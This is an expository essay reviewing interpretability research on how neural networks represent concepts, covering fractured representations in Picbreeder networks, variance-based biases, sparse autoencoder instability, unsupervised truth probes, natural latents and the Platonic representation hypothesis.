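Abstraction describes only the concepts that a researcher has chosen and labelled. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) instead looked at every unit in some very small networks. Each network draws a single picture by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. Each hidden unit's activations also form a picture, which makes the whole computation visible.

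Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations. A user saw 15 images and chose parents for the next set, while an algorithm mutated the networks that drew them. One lineage produced a skull, and the researchers took a layered version of its network, replaced the weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The retrained network's picture was effectively identical to the original.

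The networks looked very different inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and separate units corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units showed irregular patches, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing one weight in the bred network could widen the mouth or close an eye, while changing any one weight in the trained network distorted the skull in ways that made no visual sense.

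Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of representation fractured and entangled. Fractured means that separate pieces of the network handle what could be one concept, such as the symmetry of the face, and entangled means that pieces that should be independent affect each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation. Both networks compute the same function, so a preference for simple functions cannot favour one over the other. A preference for short descriptions would not guarantee a factored representation either. The researchers point out that the most compressed way to draw one skull need not have a separate part for opening the mouth.

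The contrast remained when the researchers looked at the main directions of variation across units and when they moved the weights in random directions. This is evidence against the trained network being orderly in some combination of units that nobody plotted. The contrast also appeared with other pictures and in trained networks that used only ReLU.

The comparison is less even than it looks, though. Picbreeder's users kept images they liked, and each image had to come from a small change to an earlier one, which favours networks that still draw coherent images after small changes. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before any of them resembled a face. Gradient descent only had to match one fixed picture, and nothing in its training favoured networks that could draw a different skull. An earlier study by Woolley and Stanley suggests that this difference in goals matters more than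 the choice of algorithm. When they used Picbreeder's own algorithm to reproduce a fixed target picture, the networks were also more bloated than the originals.

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) found that gradient descent can reach orderly solutions to the same drawing task, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection densities. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests the claim in its title by fine-tuning both kinds of network on variations of a picture, such as a skull with a moving mouth. In four of its five tasks, the variations come from changing a single weight in the bred network, which gives that network an advantage. The fifth task is a control, with a variation chosen not to favor the bred network.

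### Beyond small drawing networks

For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on odd failures as evidence. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a list but made mistakes when doing the same with words in a sentence. It could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's.

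Failures like these are weak evidence of fracture. A model may be worse with words because replacing some of them makes a sentence ungrammatical, and pictures of unusual ape hands are probably rare in training data. GPT-4 no longer made the counting error, and the researchers reply that better output can hide the same disorder. The skull example supports this, but it also means that outputs alone can't confirm or refute their hypothesis for large models.

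Studies of internal mechanisms give more direct evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a transformer trained on the board game Othello. It found that the transformer had learned many narrow rules instead of the game's general ones. One rule applied only when a player had just moved to a particular square and two neighbouring squares were occupied.

Other studies have found the opposite. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained transformers to predict sequences generated by several independent hidden processes. With five processes of three states each, tracking the probability of every joint state takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. The transformers learned the separate form, even when they had more than enough dimensions for the joint one. Hong et al. (2026), in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based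 Language Models*, gave language models a few examples of tasks that depended on a hidden number and found low-dimensional parts of the representation whose geometry followed that number.

These results come from ordinary training, so gradient descent does not always produce fractured representations. The data may explain much of the difference from the skull experiment. The hidden processes varied independently over many sequences, and every rendered shape appeared in every colour. In the skull experiment, the mouth never moved and the eyes never closed, so nothing in the data separated the parts. If this is right, fracture should be most common where a model has seen few variations of a concept, which is also where Kumar and colleagues expect it to do the most harm. They suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, then eight and so on, to see whether its representation ever becomes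 unified.

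## Why prominent features are not always the ones used

A clear direction for a concept in a model's activations shows that the model represents the concept, but not how much its answers depend on it. Researchers often assume that a prominent feature, one that accounts for much of the variation in a network's activations, matters a great deal to what the network computes. They can test this assumption on networks that compute two features equally well.

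### One network, two features

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network on lists of 32 binary digits. The network had an easy task, copying a single digit, and a hard one, giving the parity of four other digits. Each feature had its own output, so the network couldn't use one as a shortcut for the other. By the end of training, the network got both outputs right on new inputs.

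They then measured how much of the variation in the last layer before the outputs each feature explained. They used linear regression to predict the activations from the feature's value and calculated

share = 1 − (mean squared error of the prediction)/(total variance of the activations).

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explained more than 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one about 5 per cent. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

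A network can work well while relying on a less prominent feature, because the output layer can give a weak signal a large weight. Flipping a binary feature shifts the average activations by some distance, and the feature's share of the variance is proportional to the square of that distance. A tenfold difference in share is therefore only about a 3.2-fold difference in distance, and an output weight 3.2 times as large makes up for it.

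### Why learning order is only part of the answer

The network learned the easy feature first, as theories of simple-first learning predict. To test whether this order explained the gap, Lampinen and colleagues trained other networks on the hard feature alone until they had mastered it, then added the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more of the variance.

Another cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in many more ways than it can copy a digit. To compute "exclusive or" for X and Y, for example, it can check that at least one is true but not both. It can also check separately for "X without Y" and "Y without X" and combine the results. These methods produce different intermediate activations, and a regression on the final answer misses most of these activations.

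To include these intermediate steps, the researchers predicted the activations from all 16 possible patterns of the four digits instead of from their parity alone. The gap remained large in networks that had learned both features together. It disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature was slightly ahead. Learning order and the variety of methods therefore explain most of the gap together, but neither explains it alone.

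The preference for simple features also has exceptions. With the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, the hard feature was slightly more prominent. In image networks trained to output an object's colour, shape and texture, colour was the easiest feature to learn. It was also the most prominent in plain convolutional networks, but in ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, shape was. Features also took up more variance if they were common in the training data, had many possible values, or came early in a transformer's output. A feature's prominence is therefore not a reliable sign of how simple it is or whether the network uses it.

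### What the common methods miss

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most, and researchers often plot only the first two or three. In the network with two outputs, a plot of the first two shows two clusters that correspond to the easy feature, but the hard feature isn't visible. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only these two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time but performed at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better.

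Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by measuring how far apart each one places every pair of inputs and then correlating the two sets of distances. Prominent features dominate those distances. A network that computed both an easy feature and a hard one looked very similar to a network trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained only on the hard feature didn't look particularly similar to each other. In this case, the analysis measured which feature was prominent much better than it measured which tasks the networks could do.

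One objection is that this is not a bias, because the representations differ for good reason. Parity requires a different computation from copying a digit, and the difference in variance affects, for example, how large a disturbance it takes to change an answer. Lampinen and colleagues raise this objection and have some sympathy with it, but reply that anyone who treats variance as a measure of importance will still go wrong, whatever we call the difference. Their reply seems right, since the network has to produce both outputs correctly.

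A feature's prominence may help predict whether a model will use it after further training, even when it is a poor guide to whether the model uses it now. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished network's representations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. Similarly, Lovering and colleagues found that language models tend to adopt easily extracted features during fine-tuning.

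### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders, which the previous section introduced, are meant to give a fuller inventory. Researchers call the learned list of features a dictionary, and they build and interpret it in these steps:

1. The researcher runs a large amount of text through a language model and records the activations h at one layer.
2. An encoder computes a strength for each feature in the dictionary, z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc). The function σ sets most strengths to zero and leaves none of them negative.
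3. A decoder multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results, ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.
4. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the reconstruction error |h − ĥ|². It also either penalises the strengths or keeps only the k largest for each token, a version called TopK.
5. The researcher, or another language model, reads the passages where each feature is active and writes a description of it.

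An autoencoder's dictionary may not match the model's own concepts, even though nobody specifies which concepts it should find. Lampinen and colleagues point out that training to minimise squared error favours reproducing high-variance features. Omitting a feature that explains 5 per cent of the variance adds a tenth as much error as omitting one that explains 50 per cent. They inferred this from the formula rather than from an experiment. A dictionary with thousands of entries has room for many minor features, so the size of the problem in practice is uncertain.

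### Same data, different dictionaries

If a dictionary lists a model's own features, a second autoencoder trained on the same data should produce much the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of the two dictionaries as closely as possible and counted a feature as shared if the cosine of the angle between the matched directions was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. This threshold allows angles of up to about 46 degrees, but random directions in so many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

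Dictionaries of about 32,000 features for a small Pythia model shared only 42 per cent of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, shared 30 per cent. Across nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so a single dictionary can miss concepts that another contains.

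Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to a change of seed (the number that sets the random choices). Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies reporting more than 90 per cent overlap used smaller dictionaries and an older design, with ReLU and a penalty on the strengths. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap when they used that design or smaller dictionaries.

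In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to measure how stable individual features are. They called a feature stable if at least 95 per cent of the other runs had a similar one, and unstable if at most 5 per cent did. The table compares three designs with 16,384 features each. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

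| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the studies used different models and matching rules, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. The ReLU design is more stable but reconstructs less accurately. Longer training improved stability up to a point, but about 8 per cent of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

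GPT-2's predictions depended mostly on the stable features. When the researchers removed some of these from the reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2, its predictions became much worse. Removing four times as many unstable features had only a modest effect. Unstable features were active less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens against 0.44 per cent for stable ones, but removing four times as many still took out more activations in total. Many of the unstable features responded to superficial properties of the text, such as fragments of words.

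### Larger dictionaries and the blue square

Dictionary size also changes the features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its features cannot be divided further. They tested completeness by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. A feature had supplied something new if the reconstruction improved, and mostly duplicated what was already there if it got worse. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary for GPT-2, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

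To test whether features could be divided, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so they did not fully account for many of the features.

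Leask and colleagues blame the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features needs two of them to describe a blue square, while a dictionary of nine colour-and-shape combinations needs only one. The penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, even though the model may handle colour and shape separately. A measure in bits would not favour it, because choosing one of nine combinations takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, the same as choosing one colour and one shape. The larger dictionary would also take more bits to describe.

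### Does the dictionary list the model's own units?

These results count against the claim that a single dictionary lists the natural units of a model. The list depends on the random seed, the size of the dictionary and the form of the penalty, none of which are facts about the model. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. Their conclusion is close to Goodman's lesson about green and grue, since the same activations can be described in more than one vocabulary.

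This instability could come from the autoencoder, whose training can reach many different solutions for the same activations, so it doesn't show that the model has no natural units. The previous section described broad features that reappear in larger dictionaries, which suggests that some units do not depend on the autoencoder.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that unstable features often divide a stable region in different ways, much as two maps can use different grids for the same area. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane. Autoencoders nearly always recovered the other 80, but features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. In GPT-2, the leading directions among the unstable features were also similar from run to run.

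The picture is less neat in GPT-2 than in the toy example. The plane takes up 2 of 32 dimensions, whereas the unstable features in GPT-2 had an effective dimension about 60 per cent that of the activation space. Regions that large overlap considerably even by chance. The researchers also say they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

A good description is even weaker evidence than stability. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Descriptions of many of its features still scored highly on automatic tests, but few features reappeared from run to run.

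### The search for a truth direction

A probe for one particular concept faces the same difficulty. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to read from a model's activations whether a statement is true, even when the model's output is false. They looked for a direction in the activations that has the properties truth should have, instead of relying on human labels, because people may not know the answers.

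They turned each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They subtracted the average activation of all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and did the same for "no", so that a probe could not simply detect the last word. The probe then gave each statement a probability of being true, p₊ for "yes" and p₋ for "no". Training minimised

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]².

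The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rules out the useless solution of answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The method is called contrast-consistent search.

Across ten datasets, the probe averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one answer. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's went from 82.1 to 83.8. They argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the two conditions, and that truth is often prominent in the activations.

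Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the conditions perfectly. For the property "the question has an even number of letters", a probe can answer p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it does not. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. They also prove that reversing a probe's answers on any set of questions leaves a symmetrical version of the loss unchanged. A probe that tracks truth on questions about Europe and falsehood on all others therefore scores as well as a probe for truth, just as grue fits the emeralds as well as green.

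The theorems do not show that a simple probe could compute such properties from real activations, or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Many of the probes instead identified the added word every time.

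A more realistic version added an opinion, again chosen at random, from a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion. For a model trained to follow instructions, the result was equally clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. In a third version, the prompt described Alice's general attitude, and the model had to infer her opinion of each text. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes learned her opinion.

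Plots of the activations showed that Chinchilla still represented whether the review was positive, but less prominently than the word or Alice's opinion. Principal component analysis, which has no consistency conditions, made predictions similar to those of the probes. This suggests that the method's earlier success came mostly from the contrast pairs and from truth being prominent in the datasets used then. The experiments show that the two conditions do not single out a truth direction, though models may still have one.

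*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) accepts this diagnosis. Its method subtracts the averages to remove the most prominent difference between the statements, then assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge. The results of Lampinen and colleagues make that assumption look riskier, because complicated features tend to take up less variance than simple ones such as the last word of a prompt, and it may take a complicated computation to work out whether a difficult statement is true.

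Better normalisation cannot settle whose beliefs a probe has found. A language model can simulate a person with consistent opinions, and those opinions satisfy any test of consistency. Farquhar and colleagues conjecture that this problem will also affect more sophisticated unsupervised methods, but someone may yet find a condition that only the model's own knowledge meets. Agreement between runs would not be enough, because probes can agree on the wrong feature. The probes that learned Alice's explicit opinion agreed with each other more than those in the banana test did.

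### What an intervention adds

Even if a probe did find truth, that would show only that the model's activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. In the test with misleading prompts, the probe stayed accurate while the model's own answers got worse, so those answers cannot have depended only on the information the probe detected. To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers can move the activations along it and see whether the output changes.

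Lampinen and colleagues tested this in their two-output network. For each feature, they calculated the difference between the activations predicted when it was present and when it was absent, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. Moving along the easy feature's direction flipped the easy answer for every input without changing the hard answers. Moving along the hard feature's direction flipped the hard answer for every input without changing the easy answers, unless the change was extremely large. The hard direction explained far less variance, but it controlled its output just as completely, and a smaller change was enough to flip the answer.

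This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, but it applies only to the directions researchers thought to test. They usually find these with regression, principal components or clustering, so they may never test an inconspicuous feature. A strong push can also hide other causes. If two mechanisms normally contribute to an answer and the researcher pushes one hard enough to decide the answer alone, the other appears to do nothing. A large push may also produce activations that no real input would cause, and the network's response to these is weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

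Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show that a system can compute with a feature systematically without representing it in a form that a simple probe could read. This technique lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Every intermediate result is correct, but looks meaningless to anyone without the key. Such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason trained networks tend to have more readable representations.

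They suggest starting from behaviour and looking for anything the known features fail to explain. This would work in the two-output network, because pushing the easy direction never changes the hard answer, so something else must control that answer. But a language model doesn't have a short list of outputs to check.

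## Whether different models arrive at the same concepts

Researchers can also look for natural concepts by comparing separately trained models. If models that differ in design, size and training data all learn a concept, the concept is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. It could still come from something the models share, such as overlapping data or an inductive bias, rather than from the structure of the world.

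### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed that very different learners will end up with the same concepts because the world favours those concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis has three parts:

1. A few variables are enough to summarise how one part of the world affects distant parts. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is nearly all anyone needs to predict what it does to the rest of a machine.
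2. People's ordinary concepts are summaries of this kind.
3. A wide variety of learners, including neural networks, converge on the same summaries.

Any of these could be false while the others are true. Networks might converge on summaries that people do not use, for instance.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, state conditions under which one learner's concept must be recoverable from another's. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times. Call the first 500 flips X₁ and the last 500 X₂. The bias, Λ, is a latent variable, which means that nobody observes it directly. It has two properties:

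- **Mediation.** Once we know the bias, the first half of the flips gives no further information about the second: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either half is enough to estimate the bias. The share of heads in 500 flips has a standard error of at most √(0.25/500), or about 0.02.

A variable with both properties is a natural latent. Temperature is another example. We can determine the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any sizeable chunk of it, and once we know the temperature, the detailed states of two well-separated chunks are nearly independent.

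The formal definition of redundancy is stricter than the coin example suggests. It requires H(Λ | X_j) ≤ ε for each part j, where H(Λ | X_j) is the average number of extra bits needed to state Λ once X_j is known. An exact bias has endless decimal places, and 500 flips reveal only the first one or two, so the exact bias fails this test. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth mostly restores redundancy but weakens mediation. If we know only that the bias is between 0.45 and 0.55, many heads in the first half still make many heads in the second half more likely.

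The main theorem concerns two latents over the same parts. If Λ satisfies mediation with error ε_med, and Λ′ satisfies redundancy with error ε_red, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

With no errors, Λ determines Λ′. Any information the two halves share has to pass through Λ, and both halves contain Λ′, so Λ must contain it too.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate one example. Someone flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then flips it another 1,000 times. If every bias was equally likely, the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so by the theorem, knowing the bias leaves an average of at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about that majority.

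To apply this to concepts, they imagine two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. Both latents satisfy mediation. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" follows from the main theorem. For the "only if", Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because it satisfies mediation: nothing in X₁ remains unknown once he knows it. He could also use X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

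### What the theorem leaves open

The second half of that proof also shows that Bob can meet the theorem's conditions very easily. If he only stores the first 500 flips, he satisfies mediation and the bias can be approximately recovered from his records, but he has no concept of bias in any useful sense. The theorem also does not limit how complicated the translation from his latent to Alice's may be. It could be as hard to read as the encrypted calculations that Lampinen and colleagues discuss.

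Two trained networks also rarely make exactly the same predictions, and the error bounds allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy but not for different predictions about the observations. Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined from each part alone and the parts are independent given that quantity.

The proof does not involve training. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally for convergence on the grounds that a natural latent is both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. A system with limited capacity for passing on information would benefit from keeping the smallest mediator, and one that must cope with missing inputs would benefit from tracking what is redundant. This argument makes the third part of the hypothesis plausible for networks but does not prove it.

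Natural latents rule out some versions of grue but not others. Suppose a jeweller cuts each green or blue gem in two, and the halves have only their colour in common. Colour is then a natural latent, but grue is not, because neither half shows when the gem was first examined. If the jeweller writes that date on both halves, the natural latent becomes the pair "colour and date". But "grue or bleen, and date" contains the same information, so it is also a natural latent. The conditions for a natural latent therefore determine what information it contains, but not which vocabulary a learner uses to express it.

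### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some models learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall, with the shadows standing for the data that models learn from.

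Activations in two networks are not directly comparable, because the same position in the list can mean different things. Huh and colleagues instead compare which inputs each network treats as similar. They take n pictures with captions, give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and find the k nearest neighbours of each item in each model. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two sets of neighbours for item i, the score is

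mutual nearest-neighbour overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, measuring how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours two models shared. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, which means the two models shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 neighbours expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with most of the differences unexplained. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also agreed more with each other.

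Their theoretical argument concerns contrastive learners, which train by judging whether two observations occurred close together. Under ideal conditions, the similarity such a learner assigns to observations a and b is, up to a constant,

log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

This is positive when a and b occur together more often than they would by chance. If every event had exactly one picture and one sentence, the probabilities would be the same for pictures as for sentences, so both learners would arrive at the same similarities. Real observations do not match one to one. Huh and colleagues note that a picture cannot easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and they expect the amount of information that two kinds of data share to limit how closely models can agree.

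### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures towards convergence. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less choice. Second, larger networks are more likely to reach a shared optimum if one exists. Third, networks are biased towards simple solutions, and the researchers expect this bias to grow with size, so larger networks should settle on the same solutions.

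Training on more tasks cannot by itself make models' representations converge fully, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Plato to Aristotle*. Suppose a network computes its outputs as Wh(x), where h(x) is the representation of input x and W is a matrix of output weights. For any invertible matrix V, we can replace h with Vh and W with WV⁻¹ without changing any output. No amount of data for the same task can distinguish between these versions, yet V can stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes the distances between the representations of different inputs.

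Shi and colleagues study a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. They prove that V depends on the initial weights under an idealised form of gradient descent. Two runs almost surely end with different distances, even after rescaling. With weight decay, every optimal solution for the same data has the same distances. This gives some support to the third cause, since Huh and colleagues count weight decay among the sources of simplicity bias.

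The claim that the bias toward simple functions grows with network size has less support. Mingard and colleagues found that adding layers to tanh networks weakened the bias. A preference for simple functions also need not produce similar representations. For example, Kumar and colleagues' two networks drew the same skull but represented it differently.

### Translating without examples

If two models organise texts in nearly the same way, we should be able to translate between their representations without knowing which ones match, much as we could line up two unlabelled maps by their coastlines. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, using models that turn a whole passage into a single vector, called an embedding. They embedded a million passages with one model and a different million with another, then trained a translator that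 never saw the same passage in both forms.

The translator maps both sets of embeddings into a shared space and back out. Training penalises it if a second network can distinguish its vectors from genuine ones, if a vector changes when translated there and back, or if translation alters the similarities between vectors.

The researchers tested the translator by checking whether each translated embedding was closest to its correct match among 8,192 embeddings of new passages from the same source. It was between 82 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of models. This is strong evidence of shared geometry, because the method would have failed on almost any arbitrary arrangement of points. However, training was unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several runs.

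Some of these results are less surprising because a baseline that left the vectors unchanged was right at least 99 per cent of the time in 6 of the 20 translation directions. All six were between three models built on BERT, so those models had more in common than their subject matter. The other 14 directions are a better test, because the baseline found almost no matches there.

Performance also depended on the kind of text. The translator was not trained on medical records, and its accuracy on them fell to 1 per cent for one pair but stayed at 100 per cent for one of the BERT-based pairs. Even for the pair at 1 per cent, the translator ranked the correct record far better than chance. The translation therefore preserved some of the geometry on unfamiliar text, but often not enough to identify individual records.

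### How much of the similarity is chance?

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses all the similarities between inputs instead of only the nearest neighbours. Each model gives a table K of similarities. After centring both tables, the measure works like a correlation between them:

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (|K_A| × |K_B|).

Unrelated representations still have an average CKA above zero. If two models' activations effectively use d_A and d_B dimensions, randomly pairing n inputs gives an average CKA of √(d_A × d_B)/(n − 1). With 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.10 when both models use 100 dimensions and 0.39 when both use 400. If larger models use more dimensions, they could therefore appear to converge without having learned anything in common.

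*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies this problem and a second one. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two models with 10 layers each have 100 pairs of layers, while two with 50 layers each have 2,500, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

Their correction shuffles the captions among the pictures many times and repeats the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled analyses exceed, the corrected score is

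(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below τ. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For nearest-neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

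Shi and colleagues reply that the correction can create a misleading trend of its own. Suppose a small model's best layer scores 0.5 and its threshold τ is 0.2, which gives a corrected score of 0.375. A larger model's best layer scores 0.6, but a different layer uses so many dimensions that it raises τ to 0.45. The corrected score is then only 0.27, although the best match improved. In one family of language models, the correction turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, in the middle or at the end, the trend in corrected CKA kept its sign. Global convergence therefore remains unresolved.

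Two models can also learn the same relation but express it on different scales. In an artificial setting, Shi and colleagues prove that one contrastive objective leads to squared distances D, while another leads to 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is a constant. If t is 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The distances keep their order, so the nearest neighbours stay the same, but the second distance is no longer twice the first and CKA falls below 1. A difference in distances is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned different concepts. However, several of the theorem's predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet its assumptions.

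*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also separates relations from distances. Its evidence for convergence beyond local neighbourhoods comes from minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect every input. But the trees mostly repeat the nearest-neighbour result, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links shared by vision and language models were of this kind.

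### Agreement at a coarse scale

In a set of only 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbours can still be quite different from it. The nearest neighbours of a sports car may be just a few other vehicles, and two models will agree on these if both can recognise a vehicle. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested whether the agreement would persist with more pictures and captions. With 15 million to choose from, the overlap between a vision model's 10 nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62.

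Agreement remained stable when k grew with the collection, so that the comparison always covered the nearest 1 per cent. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the fact that a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances as the collection grows. On either account, vision and language models agree on broad groupings and much less on fine ones.

The trend with capability also depended on the size of the collection. Better language models agreed more with a vision model on the small collection, but not on a collection of one million at k = 10. Koepke and colleagues also tested newer language models on the original small collection. Agreement with vision models no longer rose with ability as measured by reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, but the earlier trend partly continued for ability on two tests closer to ordinary text prediction.

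One explanation for the gap is that captions omit most of what a picture contains. Koepke and colleagues had a language model write captions of up to 500 words for photographs and found that agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. This agreement was only 51 to 58 per cent of that among vision models on a measure that ranks all pairwise distances, but 83 to 92 per cent on CKA, which a few broad patterns dominate. The researchers conclude that the models organise fine detail differently. Missing information could still contribute to the gap, because a longer caption may repeat the same objects without describing their exact shape or position.

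### A common world or common biases?

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but acknowledges no consensus on what the representations converge to. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that models trained on the same data may agree because they have learned the same quirks of that data. Agreement between models trained on different datasets is better evidence of a shared reality, and agreement between image models and text models is better still.

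But images and text from the internet are not independent samples of the world, because people choose what to photograph and write about, and they write captions to match pictures. Koepke and colleagues would expect overlapping internet data to produce broad agreement about categories. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that many developers aim for systems that reason as people do, which could also make representations more alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

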